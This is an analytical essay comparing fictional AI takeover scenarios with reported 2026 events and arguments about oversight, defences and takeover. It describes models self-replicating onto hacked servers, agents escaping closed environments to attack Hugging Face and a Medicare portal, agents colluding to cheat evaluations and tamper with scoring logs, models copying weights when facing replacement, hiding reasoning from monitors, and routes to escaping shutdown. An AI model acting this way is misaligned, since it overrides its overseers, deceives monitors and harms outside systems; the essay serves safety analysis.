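In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told a model to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). No human helped after the first instruction. The researchers counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests, and left out runs in which the model refused.

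| Model doing the copying | What it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own weights | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own weights | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's weights | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's weights | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's weights | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The two Qwen models are open-weight, so they could copy themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, which stayed with their developers, so they copied the larger Qwen model instead. The 81% therefore measures the ability to break in and install a copy, but not the ability to steal a guarded file. In some runs the agent didn't transfer the file because it worked out that it could download the same model from the internet.

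The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If every copy made another at that rate and kept finding new machines, there would be over a thousand copies after about nine hours. Suitable machines would be harder to find outside the test, because each target had no defences and one easily exploited security flaw, put there deliberately, and every target in the chain already had a powerful AI chip.

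Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared these environments to "soft jelly". He thought even moderate monitoring would make the results look far less frightening, because sending 100 GB across a company's network for every new victim is very easy to notice. Another expert, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because it needs too many resources.

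Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, drew the opposite conclusion, that people would soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI. O'Reilly seems right about the networks that companies monitor, but a worm could spread through unmonitored ones alone. Size is a better reason for calm, at least about the largest models. Sable's file is 80 times as big as the one O'Reilly had in mind, and very few machines could hold it.

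Anthropic's October study tested whether a model could install an AI on unfamiliar hardware. In a closed network of eight simulated devices, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 installed a model with 8 billion parameters, rather than a copy of itself, on all eight in four of five runs and on seven in the other. The devices required no password, so this took little hacking. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported Anthropic's estimate that they would manage it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, so it isn't a neutral judge of the danger from open models, but it did describe the limits of its tests.

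*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from the same month, is more cautious. It calls the evidence for autonomous replication speculative and conflicting, and describes the gap between doing the separate tasks and replicating under realistic conditions as "substantial". This assessment is based on two studies from 2025, RepliBench and an experiment in which a model copied itself onto a machine it already had access to. Palisade's later test also included the break-in and the chain of copies. Nobody has yet published a test in which a model steals its own well-guarded weights, earns the money for its computers and stays hidden from people who are looking for it.

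All of these experiments measure ability, since the researchers told the models what to do. There is less evidence about whether a model would choose to replicate. AISI had seen no model try it spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that come closer to testing this. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a group of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that their developers would replace them.

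### Getting rid of it

A hijacked device stops running the model once its owner or internet provider cleans it, so a self-replicating model has to spread faster than people remove it. According to the Russian article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), isolating infected networks cleared 92% of Mirai, a 2016 botnet that infected household devices, within 14 days. At a steady rate, that halves the number of infected devices every 3.8 days. A model removed at the same rate would have to double at least that often to keep its numbers.

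By Anthropic's figures, just getting a copy running on the television boxes took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150 hours (about three to six days). If every attempt worked and unprotected devices were plentiful, the smaller model would spread faster than a clean-up like Mirai's could remove it, while the larger one would barely keep up or slowly die out. Before any clean-up began, a model that doubled every two days would need about five weeks to grow from one copy to Kimwolf's 133,000.

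The comparison with Mirai may make defence look easier than it would be. Mirai tried a fixed list of passwords on a limited range of devices, and traditional worms generally stop spreading when people fix the flaws they rely on. A worm that plans each attack separately can look for another flaw. In Anthropic's study, when models gave the next generation notes about what had worked, the share of successful installations rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Simple precautions, such as banning default passwords as the UK already does, would still help a lot.

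A hidden group of rented machines might be harder to find than infected television boxes, because nobody is looking for a customer who pays the bill. METR analysed this possibility in 2024 and called it "rogue replication". According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automatic summary of the analysis, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down such groups. Even so, METR gave testing for replication less priority than testing whether models can adapt and work independently in general.

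Developers have moved in the same direction. Anthropic's safety policy originally required stricter protections for models capable of autonomous replication. The 2024 version reduced this ability to a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger those protections, as Air and colleagues point out. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. These changes make some sense if a model able to replicate would be dangerous for other reasons. But the timing is awkward, because models got much better at replication over the same two years.

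A model could also survive on other people's computers without gaining power. Anthropic's researchers describe one possible replicator as a "digital slime mold" that lives slowly on insecure machines, and they expect the world may have to get used to such replicators. A leaked model like this could be a lasting nuisance while its developer kept training better ones. Sable avoids falling behind by sabotaging its competitors, and Clippy does so by training a far larger successor.

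IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes a September 2026 warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. He had in mind a more capable version of something that had already happened that summer.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for software developers. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could attack computer systems. It had put each agent in a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but the agents got out. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found during a total of six days of work at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Magma story, now works at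 METR.

About 1,200 agents worked together through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. In Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs.

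The attack involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). The agents still ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private collections of code, and in OpenAI's own systems they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

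| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note on the message board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the board and reaching the internet |
| 9 July | First recorded action in the attack |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's main systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies suspicious activity in its own systems and investigates |
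| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents carried out the attack |

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* give the July dates, and OpenAI gives the earlier ones. Hugging Face removed the agents within about two days of their reaching its main systems. OpenAI took eleven days from the first recorded action to recognise the attack as its own, which is long enough for the whole of Clippy's takeover. It recognised the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that they no longer worked.

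The agents got out of a closed environment, reached the internet, stole passwords and ran programs on another company's machines, all of which a leaking model would also need to do. But none of these accounts describes an agent copying its own weights or setting up a model to run on Hugging Face's computers. The agents depended on models that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI could have stopped them by switching those models off.

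Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the event in stronger terms, saying that the agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Reading 956 secrets could well have given them wide access, but having access to systems isn't the same as running on them without the owner's knowledge. If the agents had started hidden copies inside OpenAI, they would have had free use of excellent computers. METR had already considered that possibility in a study of four developers. URIBurner's summary of the study, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), says that agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments inside these companies.

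### Other incidents, up to November 2026

Anthropic disclosed the same summer that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Meta reported a similar incident. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that in a separate study by AISI, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. A notification doesn't necessarily mean that an agent got into the organisation's systems.

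In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI disputes the accusations (volny.centrum.cz, *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*), and no court has yet ruled on them. The state counts cases in which agents acted outside their limits, which is a much weaker criterion than a model running where nobody can switch it off.

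Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized person. The agent never ran them. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority also had failures in November, and some people suspected a rogue AI. Investigators found that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

The October incident most relevant to removal involved Epoch AI. A research firm, Trajectory Labs, gave agents the impossible task of obtaining official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords, according to the Russian site AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon,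 but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution, found the real server's address and went back to it. After the researchers blocked direct access, the agents tried other ways to reach it. A replicator would need the same persistence when people started cutting it off. These agents, however, were trying to keep their access to a website, and Trajectory Labs could stop them by ending the experiment.

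## Whether the company and the government would notice and stop it

The researchers at Trajectory Labs were watching their agents and had little to lose by ending the experiment. In the takeover scenarios, the people in charge are paying attention to other things, or they see the danger but have strong reasons to continue.

### Why nobody stops the AI in the stories

In "Clippy", nobody is watching on the night HQU breaks out. This can explain why oversight fails for a few hours or days, which is long enough for Clippy to take over but not for an AI like Sable, whose takeover lasts years.

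Commercial pressure explains longer lapses, such as those at OpenEye and Magma.

In *AI 2027*, the managers and officials know about the evidence against Agent-4 but vote to continue because they fear a Chinese competitor two months behind. After the vote, they don't intervene, mainly because they trust a system that is useful to them. That trust doesn't depend on an emergency or a foreign enemy, and it grows as the AI gets better.

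### The dispute over Galvanic's carelessness

Sable's developer, Galvanic, ignores the warnings from its own model. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend this as realistic. They expect real companies to blunder sooner, more often and more stupidly. Developers now routinely connect smart AIs to the internet, though people used to assure Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody would be foolish enough to do so. The two see no reason to expect more caution later.

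They also admit that a careless company makes the story easier to write. A cautious Galvanic would keep control for longer, so the AI that eventually escaped would be much smarter. They would then have had to work out what such an AI might do.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a company could avert the disaster by backing off at the first few warnings. Galvanic could have connected fewer GPUs, or shut Sable down once the company noticed the scheming. But they expect a typical company to try one clever fix after another until the warnings stop. They want it instead to wait for a mature science of alignment, even if that takes many years, and to call for a shutdown of every AI company, including itself.

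Others expect companies and governments to react strongly once they can see the harm, because victims complain and sue, customers leave, and politicians want to be seen acting. For similar reasons, Kraus found the world around Sable implausibly passive. Barnett and colleagues expect people to get many chances to correct AIs before any could take over.

Both sides can accept that a company will stop training stronger models after a bad accident. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it will resume once it has fixed the particular fault, but if their critics are right, outside pressure will keep it from resuming until it has dealt with the cause.

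### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, which no company in the stories does without a struggle.

| What the company stopped | What came before | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning (August) | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Training resumed, with the largest planned run starting on 28 August |
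| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments (August) | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks for the training environments | Stricter rules for tests |
| OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models (September) | A model's escape onto the internet | 11 days | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Its researchers' safety concerns | Shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
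| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model (November) | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks | Smaller research runs continued |

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety work in August. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed.

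OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents attack its own defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, got out of their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its monitoring and barred internet access. It said the agents had found no trivial way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

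The public learned on 23 October that OpenAI had resumed training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had described new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that neither group had verified the fixes.

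Eleven days is long enough to repair a filter, but probably not to find out why models keep looking for ways around it. Most of the repairs OpenAI described were to security, which looks more like the pattern Yudkowsky and Soares predicted than a search for the cause. Still, barring internet access is a substantial restriction, and OpenAI accepted it even though it had close competitors.

The shelved release followed a similar course. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates OpenAI's decision to 28 September, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared 50 days later. OpenAI continued the product line after dropping one product and losing a few weeks.

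### Anthropic's delay

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The committee in *AI 2027* reasons similarly.

Nine months later, the company delayed its next model anyway. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and that Amodei promised a longer delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. The company wanted to protect its weights better and improve alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to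 safety and security, that more than 100 others are following, and that the company closed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models' capabilities.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the training delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, and it released new models on 9 November, so its sales continued as usual. The same critic accepts that something really changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym's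 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley considered the transfer of researchers a real sacrifice as well.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. The company was joining a stock index that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. But it weakens the assumption that a company's share price always falls when it acts cautiously.

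Fear of China affected Amodei's decision less than it affects the committee's. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up 12–23% of such a lead, but it would use up about 70% of OpenBrain's two-month lead, so the story's committee has a harder choice.

The pause is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that did nothing for six weeks of the year would still make as much progress in the other 46 as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace. Anthropic has held back only one stage of its work, so it should lose less progress than that company would.

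### The agent in the Medicare portal

The pauses began after somebody had noticed a problem. An Australian case gives a better idea of how long noticing can take.

An OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards of public models, was researching spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The dates below come mostly from documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

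| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. (still 18 June in UTC) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
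| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. It then emailed an address meant for tips from the public, in a message that TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* called "almost jaunty". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first and that its response "was not good enough". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

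OpenAI found the incident by going back through billions of test and training runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the wider review, which few victims of an intrusion could afford. The review used about 7,000 GPUs and OpenAI's own models to help read some 50 petabytes of data.

Hugging Face recognised its intruders as AI agents within days, unlike the intelligence agencies in the Sable story. Anthropic found three break-ins by its models when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

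### What governments did

The American government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. The companies promised to monitor models during training and use, and to have an internal team check the monitoring. An outside auditor and a board committee are supposed to check the companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

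On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to "aim" for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadline for hiring the auditor falls about three months after the accord and more than five months after the Hugging Face attack. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work about a month after the leaked memo sets off the political crisis.

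Existing law may have more force. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has begun investigating several AI companies, and a federal task force is considering how liability law applies to them. California has sued OpenAI over the July attack. Australia has set up a taskforce and a rapid review, is considering compulsory reporting of AI incidents, and plans an AI safety law in 2027. As of early December, none of these measures had stopped a company from training a model.

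Amodei argued that voluntary measures aren't enough. He wants a law requiring tests and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. But he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he asks for much less than Yudkowsky and Soares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

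Companies and officials seem to cooperate more quickly when the problem is a discovery rather than a model's misconduct. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the American government and restricted access to the findings. The companies say they made the report promptly, but they have not published exact dates that would confirm this.

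### Which human responses now look wrong

The stories seem too pessimistic about how readily people would stay silent and obey. In Kastner's story, submissive employees help their chief executive seize control, and in *AI 2027* a single whistleblower exposes Agent-4. In reality, more than two dozen people spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some of them wanted training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. The companies also accepted some delays before anything close to a catastrophe happened, so a world as passive as the one around Sable now seems less likely.

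*AI 2027* looks too optimistic about how quickly and forcefully the government would act. Within a month of the leak, its White House has a committee that can decide whether OpenBrain may keep using a particular model, a power the real accord does not give the government. "Clippy" also looks optimistic, because its cautious AI, LevAIthan, recognises the danger in about a day, whereas the Medicare break-in went unrecorded for up to 54 days. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on OpenBrain being able to lock down and then switch off Agent-4, and OpenAI's failed kill switch gives reason to doubt that this would always work.

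The remaining explanation is trust in a useful system. The events of 2026 hardly test it, because they mostly involved agents that broke into things, which is easy to recognise as wrong. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to remove an AI that governments and companies rely on every day and that has done nothing visibly bad.

### What the caught systems leave out

A fall in the number of incidents a company detects is weak evidence of safety, because careful AIs are harder to catch than careless ones. Suppose a company's models cause 90 careless incidents and 10 careful ones, and the company catches 90% of the careless incidents and 10% of the careful ones. It finds 81 careless incidents and one careful one, and misses nine of each. If it then prevents all the careless incidents, its count falls from 82 to one, but it still misses nine careful incidents.

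The agents that attacked Hugging Face left enough traces for investigators to reconstruct what they did. An agent using the weakness that METR and Redwood described might have left far fewer traces.

Stored records make it harder for a scheming model to hide, because it has to fool future detectors as well as current ones. OpenAI, for example, discovered the June break-in when it read logs weeks later. But AI models increasingly do the reviewing, and a reviewer that shared the scheming model's aims could ignore the evidence, much as Agent-4 covers for Agent-5.

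Employees in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* say that some of the newest models already conceal their reasoning or give their monitors misleading explanations. Those attempts failed at least partly, since researchers know about them. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The known incidents of 2026 can't settle whether that is true, because a successful trick would have gone undetected.

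## Whether control of one company leads to control of the world

An AI that has fooled everyone in its company still has only the company's resources. A government can seize the offices, freeze the bank accounts and cut off the electricity. A model running on stolen computers also needs electricity, and it depends on the owners not noticing it. In the last step of each scenario, the AI moves from this vulnerable position to one that no government can reverse.

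In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have no realistic way to regain influence. They insist that every step towards any of these outcomes needs its own argument. For example, evidence that an AI could cause a disaster doesn't show that people couldn't recover from it.

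### Money, persuasion and government adoption

The stories use five main means, and each depends on something outside the computer.

| Means | What it requires outside the computer | How long it takes in the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Banks that honour payments, and people willing to sell | Days in "Clippy", three months for the Omegas to earn $100 million a day |
| Persuasion | People in authority who act on the advice | About two months in *AI 2027*, years for the Omegas |
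| Government adoption | Officials who hand over decisions and can't take them back | About two years in *AI 2027* |
| Robots and factories | Land, metals, electricity, machine tools, and people to build the first factories | About a year in *AI 2027* |
| Weapons | Laboratories or armed forces, and someone to run them | A week in "Clippy", almost three years in *AI 2027* |

Money is probably the easiest resource to get and the easiest for a government to take away, since a bank balance is worthless if the bank refuses to pay. Turning money into buildings also takes time. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that companies can install computers fairly fast, but power grids, substations, cooling and permits take much longer. The scenarios give decent reasons to expect a capable AI could earn money, but they mostly assume it could turn that money into something a court order can't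 undo.

Persuasion is quicker because the people who already run ministries and armies do the physical work. But officials can change their minds, seek other advice or lose an election, so the AI has to keep persuading them and their successors. *AI 2027* gives an argument for why a handful of officials would keep trusting Agent-5, but assumes that the rest of the country goes along.

RAND, an American think tank, describes governments as rapidly bringing AI into systems ranging from administration to national defence. Sienicki and Sienicki trace how this could become permanent: governments hand important decisions to AI, people gradually lose real influence, and then they lose the means of getting it back. Delegation alone doesn't make the loss permanent, because a government may keep the right to decide or a replacement for the system. A ministry that could still do its work a week after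 switching off its AI has lost little control. So far there is evidence that governments are adopting AI, but only an argument that they could become unable to reverse it.

### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes the best case that AIs could defeat humanity through numbers rather than superior intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he sets aside why AIs might attack people and asks whether they would win if they all worked together and were no smarter than humans.

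Karnofsky's estimate adapts figures from an earlier report by Cotra. He supposes that training the first human-level model takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 317 million years), or some 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do whatever a skilled person can do from a computer at home. The copies could earn money to rent more machines and find ways to run more cheaply, so he thinks there could soon be billions of them.

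He chose his figures for a model that arrives around 2036. A model that needs less training leaves its developer with less computing power for running copies.

| Operations used in training | Copies for a year, at 10¹⁴ operations a second | Copies for a year, at 10¹⁵ operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 320 |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 32,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 320 million | 32 million |

The first row is the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and the last column uses Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. A cluster the size of Galvanic's gives a result in the same range as the middle row. If each of its 200,000 chips performed 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly Cotra's figure for the A100, the cluster would run 200,000 copies, and newer chips might run several times as many.

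Several hundred thousand tireless experts would be formidable, but some multinationals employ as many people. Compared with Karnofsky's version, a takeover in the next few years would therefore depend much more on the AIs being more capable than people. *AI 2027* also relies on the AIs being more capable, since it has only 300,000 copies of Agent-4.

Karnofsky argues that to keep people from switching off their servers, the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run machines. Human allies, whom the AIs have tricked, threatened or won over with promises, could rent it in their own names. The AIs might also falsify a company's records so that its server farm seems to be earning profits while it works for them. If they already operated military drones, they could defend a site or make a deal with a government. Karnofsky adds that keeping the number of AIs small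 wouldn't remove the danger, because a single escaped copy could rent spare computers and multiply.

Karnofsky calls these plans speculative, and they are the weakest part of the argument. He thinks people might hesitate to attack a headquarters, as they do with many small countries. But small countries have citizens, farms and usually allies, and took a long time to get them. A headquarters that builds robots needs deliveries and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can notice and interrupt. The estimate makes it plausible that AIs could outnumber the experts working against them, but not that they could manage without human labor. It also assumes, as Karnofsky acknowledges, that all the AIs are on the same side.

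### Would everyone else stand still?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, largely did not dispute the scenario's dates but objected that the leading AI's powers grow rapidly while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. The scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he thought a civilisation with such medicine should be able to protect itself against a disease in 2030.

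Buterin lists defences already in development: cleaner indoor air, sensors that detect unknown viruses, tests that detect an infection within hours, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He guesses that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, early warnings by 3, and stronger immunity by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would leave at most one new case per patient, too few for an outbreak to grow. He adds that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest can put filters and lamps in buildings.

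The three factors are rough guesses, and they would apply in full only if nearly everyone had the equipment. Buterin accepts that the equipment wouldn't stop tiny killer drones, and that a biological war with such an AI would be extremely dangerous even with it. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so it might not attack if there were a good chance that the attack would partly fail.

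He says the defences can work only if someone other than Consensus-1 runs local security. Consensus-1 also must not be able to hack every defence at once, or to control information so completely that nobody bothers to resist.

Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers in the long run, because developers with good bug-finding AI can repair their software before releasing it. He argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times as fast as people can't produce secure code, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario claims. His trend line of falling bug rates is weak evidence, because it comes from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. The surge in disclosed flaws after Mythos supports his view better, though it also shows how many flaws software still had.

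He wants people to protect themselves against persuasion by using their own AI, running on their own devices, to check what other AIs tell them. He doubts everyone would have one in time, but thinks the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions could.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asked in effect who would build the defenses against a takeover. In the race ending, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so politicians have no trustworthy AI to consult. Almost all the medicines of 2029 come from the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent, which can neglect any invention that would obstruct them. Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028, though as far as he remembered the scenario doesn't say so. He conceded that the real ending might be messier, more like a war than a single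 strike, but he didn't think surviving the first attack would be enough. Even if nobody could hack France's power grid, it would still face an army of robots built in the world's two largest economies.

In the same discussion, Tom Davidson suggested a way to catch an AI that withholds ideas for defences. OpenBrain's employees could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas and compare them with the AI's list. A good idea missing from the AI's list would look suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that the employees would agree on what the omission meant. He pointed out that OpenAI doesn't adopt the best proposals for limiting its own power, and few people treat this as proof of bad intent. Lukas Finnveden replied that if everyone at OpenBrain pushed for defences, the company would face much stronger pressure than OpenAI does. Kokotajlo accepted this, but expected the company's leaders to trust the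 AI.

Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before the delusions appeared. He added that even Covid-19 didn't lead to massive investment in defences. This is a fair objection to Buterin's timing, since a technically easy defence may still arrive after the attack.

Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that longer timelines would allow more time for defences, and both worry about plans that rely on one dominant AI. They mainly disagree about whether anyone outside the two leading projects would still have a capable and trustworthy AI by 2028. If someone does, Buterin's defences are a serious obstacle to a takeover, but otherwise probably nobody builds them. The easy takeover in *AI 2027* therefore depends on the industry being this concentrated, an assumption that the race ending does not examine and that Kokotajlo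 explained only afterwards.

### What RAND could not rule out

Three researchers at RAND looked for ways AI could kill everyone. Their leader, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, using scenarios that involved nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

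RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too scattered. They couldn't rule out extinction by disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species, so the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), heat-trapping gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but the researchers found it unclear how AI would help cause this.

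In every case, the AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people for long enough, and the ability to run without human maintainers. RAND's method is good at finding obstacles like these, but it can't rule out a weapon that nobody on the team thought of. The team analysed the threats mainly one at a time, though it accepted that combining them would raise the risk.

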